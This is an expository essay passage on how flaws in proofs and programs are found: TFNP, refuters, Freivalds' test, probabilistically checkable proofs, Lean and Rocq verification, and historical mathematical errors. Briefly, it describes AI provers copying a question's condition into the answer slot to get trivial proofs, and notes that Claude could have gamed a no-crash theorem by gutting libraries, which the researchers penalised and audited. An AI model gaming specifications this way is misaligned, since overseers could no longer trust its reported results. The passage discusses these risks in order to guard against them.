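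The flaw finder does most of the evaluating, and the result is only as good as its search. If it had tried only the numbers 0 and 1, it would have accepted the program in round 4, which is right on all four pairs of those numbers. In the first four rounds it needed to find only one bad pair, but in the fifth it had to show that there were none. It could do this by checking all 65,536 pairs. For 64-bit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, too many to check, so it would need an argument instead. This program has a short one. If *x* ≥ *y*, the output is *x*, and otherwise it is *y*, so the output is always the larger number.

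### Flaws that must exist

An evaluator usually doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find (premise 3), but even a guarantee that one exists might not make the search easy. Theorists study searches with such a guarantee under the name TFNP, for "total functional NP". A TFNP problem asks for a short *y* that stands in some relation to the input *x*, where a fast algorithm can check the relation and every *x* has at least one such *y*.

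For example, suppose a small circuit assigns each of 2¹⁰⁰ numbered pigeons to one of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 holes, and the task is to find two pigeons in the same hole. Such a pair must exist by the pigeonhole principle, and anyone can check a proposed pair by running the circuit once on each pigeon. But nobody knows a fast way to find a pair for every circuit.

The guarantee that a solution exists does limit how hard a problem can be. Nimrod Megiddo showed that no TFNP problem can be as hard as SAT unless NP equals coNP. Suppose we could quickly translate every formula into a TFNP problem, and every solution of that problem back into a correct answer about the formula. An unsatisfiable formula, one that no assignment makes true, would also become a problem with a solution. That solution would be short evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable, and having such evidence for every unsatisfiable formula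 would make NP equal to coNP.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou expressed the search for an error in a proof as a problem of this type, called Wrong Proof. The input is a small circuit that takes a line number and outputs that line of the proof, along with the numbers of the earlier lines it relies on. With *n* input bits, the circuit describes a proof of 2ⁿ lines. Two particular lines contradict each other, which could not happen if every line followed the rules of logic. At least one line must therefore break the rules, and the task is to find such a line.

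With a written proof of 1,000 lines this is easy, since 1,000 checks are certain to find the error. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Reductions in TFNP*, note that the same is true in any proof system when someone has written the proof out in full. But 100 input bits describe a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ lines. Each line is just as quick to check as before, but at a billion lines a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. If only one line is bad, a million random checks would hit it with a probability below 10⁻²⁴. (Probabilistically checkable proofs get round this by using a format in which any error shows up in many places.)

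Goldberg and Papadimitriou show that a fast general method for finding the bad line would also solve the problem of the 2¹⁰⁰ pigeons. They use the circuit to build two proofs with opposite conclusions. In a toy version, four pigeons are in holes 2, 1, 3 and 1. The first proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time to establish that two pigeons must share a hole. The second goes through all six pairs, states that each pair is in different holes, and concludes that no two pigeons share one. Its only bad line is the one about the second and fourth pigeons, which are both in hole 1, so anyone who finds that line has found the pair that shares a hole.

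Other problems, including factoring, can be translated into finding the bad line in a proof in the same way. For factoring, the translation must be allowed to use random choices. A fast method for finding the bad line would therefore also break RSA. Finding an error in a long proof can be as hard as factoring, even when each step is small and checkable.

An evaluator can reject such a proof without finding the error, because the contradiction is reason enough. Someone who wants to repair the proof, or to know which of the two conclusions to keep, has to find the error.

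### Following an error back to its source

If we can tell which lines are false, there is a better method than checking lines at random. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (Li, Li and Ren, 2024) describes it for resolution. If we have a resolution proof that a set of clauses is contradictory, and an assignment that supposedly satisfies them all, one of the two must be wrong.

The search starts at the last line, the contradiction, which is false. A valid step cannot derive a false line from true ones, so either this step is invalid or one of the lines it cites is also false. If a cited line is false, the search moves to that line and repeats the check. Each move goes to an earlier line, so the search must end at an invalid step or at a starting clause that the assignment makes false.

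The length of the walk depends on how far back each line of the proof reaches for the lines it relies on. If each line relies on one about halfway back, a walk through 2¹⁰⁰ lines takes about 100 moves. If each line relies only on the one before it, the walk could take 2¹⁰⁰ moves, and nobody knows a general shortcut. Li and colleagues include a proof that finding the bad step is complete for the class PLS, which covers problems where a series of small improvements must eventually stop. A general shortcut for finding the bad step would therefore give a shortcut for every problem in that class.

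Frege proofs can make the search harder. Beckmann and Buss, in *The NP Search Problems of Frege and Extended Frege Proofs*, study the search for errors in Frege proofs described by a fast function. A single formula in such a proof may be too long to read, so we may be unable to tell which lines are false and follow them back. Thapen shows that the class of TFNP problems matching Frege systems contains both PLS and the search for two pigeons in one hole.

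Li and colleagues' main result concerns a different kind of guarantee. By Haken's theorem, any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle that is shorter than a certain exponential length must contain an invalid step, so an evaluator can reject it just by counting its lines. Li and colleagues measure how hard it is to find the invalid step by how many parts of the proof a searcher has to look up. They show that the task is exactly as hard as a combination of two simpler ones. The first is the sort of walk described above, and the second is like finding a file that a compression program damages. If a program squeezes 2*N* different files into *N* codes, it can restore at most half of them correctly, so a randomly chosen file is damaged at least half the time. Since random choice solves the second task quickly, a searcher who can do the walks quickly can also do the combined task quickly.

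They also show that, for every statement that needs long resolution proofs, finding the error in a resolution proof that is too short is at least this hard. There is no comparable result for Frege systems, because nobody knows of a statement that needs long Frege proofs.

### Algorithms that find the errors of other algorithms

A *refuter* is an algorithm that finds the mistakes of another algorithm. Suppose an algorithm A is meant to compute a function *f*. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a refuter for A as a fast algorithm that takes a length *n* and prints an input of that length. For infinitely many *n*, A must give the wrong output on the printed input. The refuter's designer may study A first.

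Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved earlier that if P differs from NP, every fast algorithm for SAT has a refuter. Their proof runs the algorithm on a formula about its own failures. Let A be a fast algorithm that takes a formula and outputs either an assignment that makes it true or "none found". If P differs from NP, A must sometimes output "none found" when such an assignment exists. For each length *n*, the refuter builds a new formula that can be true only if its variables encode a formula of length *n*, an assignment that makes that formula true, and a run of A on it that ends in "none found". The refuter then gives the new formula to A. If A outputs an assignment, the refuter can read off a formula on which A fails. If A outputs "none found" although a suitable assignment exists, A has failed on the new formula.

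Finding these flaws takes no new insight for each algorithm, because the procedure is always the same. Chen and colleagues prove similar theorems for many other conjectures, including the conjecture that P differs from PSPACE. In that case the refuter prints questions with many alternating quantifiers, and there is probably no short way to show that A's answers to them are wrong. Such a refuter would find flaws quickly without being able to confirm them. Chen and colleagues find this very counterintuitive, since confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one.

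Refuters can be hard to build even where the failure is easy to prove, and Chen and colleagues call the opposite intuition "wildly inaccurate". Suppose a method must decide whether ones make up more or less than half of a long string of bits, when their share differs from one half by at least ε. Any method that samples far fewer than 1/ε² bits (roughly 10,000 for ε = 0.01) will sometimes get the answer wrong. This is basic statistics, yet a sufficiently simple refuter for all such methods would prove that P differs from NP.

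For some false claims, no fast deterministic refuter can exist. One example is the claim that every string of *n* bits has a short program that prints it within some generous time limit. Nearly all long strings are counterexamples, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. But a fast deterministic refuter would itself be a short program, so no string it printed could be a counterexample. Tossing a coin *n* times would almost certainly produce a counterexample, but confirming it would require ruling out every short program.

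### Finding errors in small circuits

In *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), Marco Carmosino, Ngu Dang and Tim Jackman built refuters for some specific circuits. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its *n* input bits are 1. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in 1974 that a circuit for XOR needs at least 3(*n* − 1) gates, counting AND and OR gates but not NOT gates. Every smaller circuit must therefore be wrong on some input, and Carmosino, Dang and Jackman gave a fast algorithm that finds one.

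Schnorr's method, gate elimination, fixes one input bit at 0 or 1 and simplifies the circuit. In a correct circuit, some choice of bit and value always removes at least three gates and leaves a circuit that computes XOR, or its negation, on the other bits. Repeating this step gives the lower bound. The refuter applies the same steps to a circuit that is too small to compute XOR. Either a step fails in a way that reveals an input on which the circuit is wrong, or the circuit shrinks until the refuter can try every remaining input.

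Take a circuit with four gates that is supposed to compute the XOR of *a*, *b* and *c*, which needs six:

((*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)) OR *c*.

Setting *a* to 0 turns *a* OR *b* into *b* and *a* AND *b* into 0, and the AND that joins them also reduces to *b*. This removes three gates and leaves *b* OR *c*. One gate is too few for the XOR of two bits, and trying the four remaining inputs shows that *b* = *c* = 1 gives 1 instead of 0. The original circuit is therefore wrong on the input 0, 1, 1.

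Some circuits with exactly 3(*n* − 1) gates are correct, so an error is no longer guaranteed. The refuter can fix a bit at 0 and be left with a correct smaller circuit, even though the original circuit has errors only on inputs where that bit is 1. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, solved this by fully describing the correct circuits of this size. They are all trees of three-gate blocks, each computing the XOR of two bits or its negation. A fast algorithm can recognise such a tree, go back one step and try the other value. For 100 bits and 297 gates, it either finds an error or establishes that there is none, without trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

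The method relies on a description of every correct circuit of that size, and theorists rarely have one for other functions. It also stops working for XOR when the circuit can have many more gates. We could take a correct XOR circuit and add gates that flip its output whenever some formula is true. The new circuit is wrong exactly on the assignments that make the formula true, so finding its errors in general means solving SAT.

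The second paper also has a refuter for circuits that use some of their input bits to select one of the others, and a weaker result for *affine dispersers*. An affine disperser is a function that takes both values, 0 and 1, on every sufficiently large set of inputs of a certain regular kind. Given a circuit that is too small, the algorithm finds such a set on which the circuit's output never changes. The circuit must be wrong on some input in the set, but finding that input may require a further search like SAT.

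### Worst cases and typical proposals

If P differs from NP, no fast algorithm finds every flaw that is quick to confirm. We still would not know how often a good algorithm fails, or whether it fails on any proposal people care about. Engineers use SAT solvers, programs that search for assignments, on many large practical problems, and Fortnow notes that these solvers could work perfectly well on the problems that matter to us even if P differs from NP. If P equals NP, the algorithms for finding these flaws could still be too slow to use.

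For many years researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that some searches must be very slow. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own refutation. Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)) steps, where the *O* hides a constant factor. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, so it can establish either that a proposal has a flaw or that it has none.

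That is still slow. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.7 million. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm to ever beat existing SAT solvers. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Arguments that rely on the hypothesis to show that a search is hard no longer work, though their conclusions may still be true.

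Any claim about typical proposals depends on where the proposals come from. Goldberg and Papadimitriou mention a proof by Pavel Hubáček and colleagues that if some NP problems are hard on average, and not just in the worst case, then so are some TFNP problems. Flaws could then be hard to find in ordinary instances, even when they are guaranteed to exist. But hardness on average is a stronger assumption than P differing from NP, and nobody has proved either.

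Existing tools may well find an honest engineer's mistakes easily. But if P differs from NP, an adversary who knows which flaw finder the evaluator uses can apply the method of Gutfreund and colleagues to quickly produce flawed proposals that the flaw finder will miss, at infinitely many lengths.

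## Formats that make flaws cheap to find

An adversary has that advantage only against an evaluator who will consider proposals in any format. An evaluator who sends back any proposal that doesn't follow a suitable format can make flaws easy to find, even when the proposer wants to hide them. A format does this if every flaw shows up in some small part of the proposal, a fixed rule determines whether each part is sound, and the evaluator can check every part.

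Unless someone has altered the printed digits, any mistake in a completed sudoku leaves at least one of the 9 rows, 9 columns or 9 boxes without some digit from 1 to 9, so 27 quick checks are enough to detect it. The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime can't be confirmed by checking every value, because the list of values never ends. Checking every beam of a bridge can also miss a flaw, because each beam may be strong enough by itself and the bridge may still collapse when the wind makes them sway together.

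### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant*, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal if it has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

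1. The author states the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The author writes a proof, mostly as short commands called *tactics*, such as an instruction to argue by induction.
3. Lean expands the tactics into a complete record of every inference.
4. A small program called the *kernel* tests each inference in the record against a fixed list of rules. It accepts the theorem only if they all pass.

One proof that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always odd uses induction. At *n* = 0 the value is 41, and going from *n* to *n* + 1 increases it by 2*n* + 2, which is even. A proof assistant's kernel has to check that 41 is odd, that the increase is 2*n* + 2, that this is even, that an odd number plus an even number is odd, and that the conclusion follows by induction. If the proof gives the increase as 2*n* + 3 by mistake, that line fails the check, however persuasive the rest of the proof looks.

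Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, note that the tactics need not be trusted, because acceptance depends on the kernel. The proposer can therefore be an AI model whose thinking nobody can follow. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took people months to verify.

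The kernel is a program and can have flaws. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept an invalid proof. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a short, nonsensical proof that appeared in Lean with the usual check marks. The proof exploited a fault in how Lean splits strings of text, which Lean's developers have since patched. These faults are serious, but repairing one protects every later proof, and a second kernel by different programmers can recheck the same record of inferences.

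### Checking an output without trusting the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced *program checking* in 1989. A checker receives a program and an input, and may run the program on that input and others, but doesn't need to analyze its code. If the program is correct on every input, the checker should accept. If its output on the given input is wrong, the checker should reject with high probability, whatever the program outputs on other inputs.

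An older test by Rūsiņš Freivalds does this for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. We get the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product *AB* by multiplying each number in row *i* of *A* by the corresponding number in column *j* of *B* and adding the results. This schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. Suppose an untrusted program outputs a matrix *C* and we want to know whether *C* = *AB*.

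1. Toss a coin for each of the *n* columns and write the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two answers differ.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program outputs 51 instead of 50. The coin tosses have four possible results.

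| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The test catches any wrong matrix at least half the time. Suppose column *j* of *C* is wrong, and fix every coin toss except toss *j*. Changing toss *j* from 0 to 1 adds column *j* of *C* to one answer and column *j* of the true product to the other. These columns differ, so the two answers must differ for at least one value of toss *j*.

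For *n* × *n* matrices, each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3*n*² single multiplications. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a billion. If each round misses a wrong matrix with probability at most 1/2, the chance that 20 independent rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰).

An adversary who knows exactly how the test works can't exploit that knowledge, as long as we toss the coins after the program has produced its output. The method of Gutfreund and colleagues for fooling a known flaw finder doesn't work here, because every wrong matrix fails for at least half of the possible tosses. But the test relies on the algebra of matrices, so a checker for another problem would have to be based on a different idea. The test also checks only one output, so we have to run it again each time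 we use the program.

### Spreading an error through a whole proof

Random checks are unlikely to hit the only bad line in a long proof. A *probabilistically checkable proof* uses a format that spreads any error so widely that a few random reads will probably catch it. The simplest version uses the same idea as Freivalds' test.

Suppose someone claims to have found three bits *a*, *b* and *c* such that *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *c* are all odd. At least one of these sums must be even, because they add up to 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is even, and three odd numbers have an odd total.

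The proposer must supply a table showing whether the sum of each selection of the bits is odd or even. The evaluator then tosses coins to choose some of the rules and adds them up. If the coins select the first and third rules, the total is (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *c*), which is even exactly when *b* + *c* is even. Both rules require an odd sum, so the total must be even and the table's entry for *b* + *c* must be "even". If the proposer chose *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the entry is "odd", and the evaluator rejects the table after one lookup.

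This works just as well with 1,000 rules. If only one fails, half of all selections include it and expose the error. If several fail, half of the selections still contain an odd number of failures, which also exposes the error.

A dishonest proposer might fill in a table that matches no choice of bits. The evaluator therefore also looks up random selections in threes, such as *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *c*, where the first two entries determine the third. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that a table which nearly always passes this test must agree almost everywhere with an honest one. To avoid the few entries that may still be wrong, the evaluator can compute each entry it needs from two others chosen at random.

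A table for 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and it would need even more to cover the products of bits that steps in a real proof also involve. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that proofs can be written in a more compact format, based on polynomials, whose length is only a fixed power of the original proof's length. The evaluator reads a fixed number of bits in each test, however long the proof is. If a test catches a false proof half the time, 20 independent tests all miss it about once in a million.

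The table can also help locate the error. If an odd number of the selected rules fail and the selection is split in two, one half will contain an odd number of failures. The evaluator can look up which half and split it again. With 1,000 rules and a correct table, about ten lookups lead to a single broken rule. The 2¹⁰⁰-line proofs that Goldberg and Papadimitriou studied have no such table, and nobody could write one.

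### Writing the proof in the format

A computer can mechanically turn a formal proof into a probabilistically checkable one, but someone has to supply the formal proof first. For software, this used to take a lot of work. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, took about 2 person-years to build and 20 to verify. AI has since made such proofs much less work to write. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days with Claude writing the proofs. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, around 240 for each line of code.

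Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect those lines, because Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. But they laid out the overall plan, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the text of their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor's official mathematical model, on which the proof relies.

### Errors in the formal statement

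A proof assistant verifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but no fixed rule determines whether the statement means what its author intended.

A problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all real numbers *x* with √(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1) > ½. The answer is every *x* from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √31/8, which is about 0.304. The problem is part of miniF2F, a collection of formal statements that researchers use to test AI provers. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discover and Prove* that the formal version requires a proof only that every *x* satisfying the inequality lies in this range, not that every number in the range satisfies the inequality.

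A wrong answer could pass in the same format. Suppose someone proposes the range from −1 up to 1. This is wrong because the left side is only about 0.36 at *x* = 0.5. But every solution does lie between −1 and 1, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of that. The flaw is that the theorem omits the converse, that every number in the range is a solution.

Liu and colleagues found about 15 such mismatches in miniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems, and about 20 among the 149 problems in FIMO. Experts wrote both collections. The most common error concerned largest and smallest values. If the smallest possible value of a quantity is 5, a formal statement that the quantity is never below 5 is true, but so is a statement that it is never below 4. The formal statement also has to require that the quantity reaches the stated value.

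Making the prover supply the answer creates another loophole. Liu and colleagues saw provers copy the condition from the question into the space for the answer. For the olympiad problem, such an answer would be "all *x* with √(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1) > ½". The proof is then trivial but valid, so Liu and colleagues had to exclude such results by hand.

A simpler check for research papers is whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper at all. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a passage on Mastodon in which Xena looked at 290 of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts with Lean code and counted about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

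The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it doesn't verify a written argument that it doesn't follow. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result covers every possible text, but an author who knows what they meant can often remove the ambiguity.

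Checking a statement therefore still requires the old kind of flaw search, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Trying examples helps, as *x* = 0.5 did above. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types "echo hello world", xv6 can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so they pointed out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds.

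### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programmers often look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running software on huge numbers of random inputs. They write a small test program, called a fuzz harness, that passes each input to the software. But a 64-megabyte input has more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^(500,000,000) possible inputs, and fuzzing can try almost none of them.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Pre-QED*.

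1. A compiler turns the library and its existing fuzz harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem to prove. The theorem is that on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
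4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the procedure starts again with the new program.

Claude could have made the theorem easy to prove by rewriting a library to do almost nothing. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, and logged and audited every one.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total at 180 million. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

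This isn't directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because seL4's proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. They show that the code does what its specification requires. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on these proofs, completed a proof that seL4 stops applications from learning information without authorisation on a common type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). A library that never crashes could still give wrong answers or leak secrets, unless its harness tests for that.

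The no-crash theorem also covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in chunks. The library should never return more data than remain, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total length. With 64 bytes of data, a first request for 40 bytes works. A second request for 40 should return the remaining 24, but the library copies 40 again and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes them, so the theorem about the harness is true and the proof is valid, even though any ordinary user of the library could trigger the bug.

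The proofs also assume that the programs are single-threaded and that the models of RISC-V and Linux are correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a similar proof for a program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. A proof about a program may also leave out the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

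Stronger theorems require longer statements. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that users can authenticate each other. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long. People still have to judge whether the specifications and processor models that the proofs rest on, about 26,000 lines, are right.

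For software libraries, Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. On the library that reads in chunks, such a harness would read twice, and the attempt at a proof would expose the bug. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries. The proofs are harder because they must cover sequences of any length. Someone also has to decide which sequences are legal, and if they wrongly exclude reading twice, the theorem will again not cover the bug.

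## Cases where finding the flaw took a discovery

Few mathematicians write their proofs in Lean, which would let a computer check them, and no fixed rule can show that a new cipher is safe from every attack. Somebody therefore has to notice the flaw. Publication dates in mathematics and cryptography show how long some flaws went unnoticed, and the people who found them have often described how they did it and how hard it was to convince others.

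A proof can be flawed even if its theorem is true. *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue by the philosopher Imre Lakatos that first appeared in 1963 and 1964, calls a counterexample *local* if it refutes a step of the argument and *global* if it refutes the conclusion. Its main example is Euler's formula, which says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One old proof removes a face, flattens the rest, cuts it into triangles and removes the triangles one at a time, on the grounds that this never changes the total. But taking a triangle from the middle removes a face and no edges or corners, so the total drops by one. This counterexample is local because the cube still obeys the formula. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it is a global counterexample, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

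### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof until Percy Heawood published its flaw in 1890.

Kempe coloured maps one country at a time. The hard case is when the last country has five neighbours that already use all four colours, say red, blue, red, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe wanted to recolour both red neighbours so that the last country could be red.

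1. Take one red neighbour and the connected patch of red and yellow countries around it. Swap red and yellow throughout the patch.
2. Take the other red neighbour and the connected patch of red and green countries around it. Swap red and green throughout that patch.

If no simpler recolouring works, chains of other countries fence off each patch, so either swap is safe on its own. But the first swap turns some yellow countries red and the second turns some green countries red. If one of those yellow countries borders one of those green ones, making both swaps leaves two neighbouring countries red.

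Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's method fails. Confirming the flaw takes a few minutes with coloured pencils, and Kempe accepted it. The counterexample is local, meaning that it refutes a step in the proof but not the theorem, because four colours are enough for the map if one chooses them differently. Heawood used what remained of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases.

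Whether finding the flaw was as hard as making the discovery therefore depends on which discovery we mean. Heawood's insight seems to have been about as hard to reach as Kempe's, which fits the objection. Both were far easier than finding a proof that works, which took another 86 years. The flaw was also easier to find than the eleven years it went unnoticed suggest. Mathematicians later found maps of only nine countries on which Kempe's method fails, so a program that tried the method on small maps would quickly find one today.

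### Conjectures that fail far out

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any *n* from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted each time, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The numbers from 1 to 10 split evenly, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 having an odd number of prime factors and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 having an even number.

The conjecture first fails at *n* = 906,150,257. Most values from there to 906,488,079 are also counterexamples, but a number picked at random below a billion would fall in that range only about once in 3,000 tries.

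Brian Haselgrove proved the conjecture false in 1958 without a counterexample. The proof combined a computer calculation with the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the primes are spread out, and showed that the even count must exceed the odd count somewhere. Haselgrove estimated that this happens around 10³⁶¹. Two years later Sherman Lehman found a much smaller counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one.

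Confirming this counterexample is unusually laborious. The simplest method is to count through all 906,150,257 numbers, which a modern laptop can do within minutes. With this method, confirming the flaw is no easier than finding it, because someone who had never heard of the counterexample would reach it by counting up from 1. The conjecture survived for 39 years mainly because nobody could count that far.

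The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is a clearer case of a flaw that was hard to find and easy to confirm. It concerns rules that use polynomials to turn a point's coordinates into new ones. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial rule should undo the first. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, mention that the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced an explicit counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026, 87 years after Keller posed the conjecture. To confirm such a counterexample, we only have to calculate the determinant and find two different points that the rule sends to the same place.

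### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, after seven years of work. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent that summer going through part of the manuscript line by line and emailing Wiles about anything unclear. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but one that Katz sent in late August exposed a gap. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, but the argument did not establish one.

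When Nick Katz questioned a step in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he had no counterexample. Someone who points out a gap in a proof can only say that they don't see why the next line follows, and the author may still have a good reason. Wiles thought at first that he could easily supply one, and he realized the problem was serious only after weeks of failed attempts. He and Richard Taylor repaired the proof in September 1994 using a different approach.

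Finding the flaw took about two months, repairing it about a year, and the original work seven years. Checking the proof took much less time than discovering it, though Katz was one of very few people who could have checked it. A proof assistant would have exposed the gap earlier, because it requires the author to fill every gap or mark it with a placeholder. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that Claude's proof contains no such placeholders.

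### Fifteen years to accept a counterexample

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published an apparent proof of a theorem in homotopy theory, which studies the features of shapes that survive stretching and bending. According to the theorem, fairly simple algebraic structures, a type of ∞-groupoid, can capture these features for every shape. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that such structures cannot do this even for the ordinary sphere, which would make the theorem false.

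Voevodsky did not accept this until the autumn of 2013. He explained in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, that he and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had not identified the mistaken step in their proof, so other mathematicians could not tell whether the proof or Simpson's argument was wrong. Voevodsky added that he and Kapranov both had strong reputations by then. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody publicly challenged it.

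This is the best historical example of what Wentworth had in mind, a flaw that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. It is weaker evidence than the fifteen years suggest, because it was the authors who took that long, and others had doubts much sooner. It still shows that a global counterexample may not settle a dispute if, unlike Heawood's map or a wrong value of a formula, it can be confirmed only by following another difficult proof.

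The same essay describes a second error, in an influential paper Voevodsky wrote in 1993. Mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and built on it. Around 1999, while lecturing on the subject, Voevodsky noticed that a key lemma was wrong as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for the main results. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. A flaw that isn't hard to find can therefore last for years if nobody is really looking for it.

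### Errors that surfaced when someone had to write out every step

Translating a proof for a proof assistant forces someone to look at every step, including those that readers usually trust. Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, quotes a *New Scientist* report that Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a proof about sixty years old while helping to translate the mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians quickly repaired the proof.

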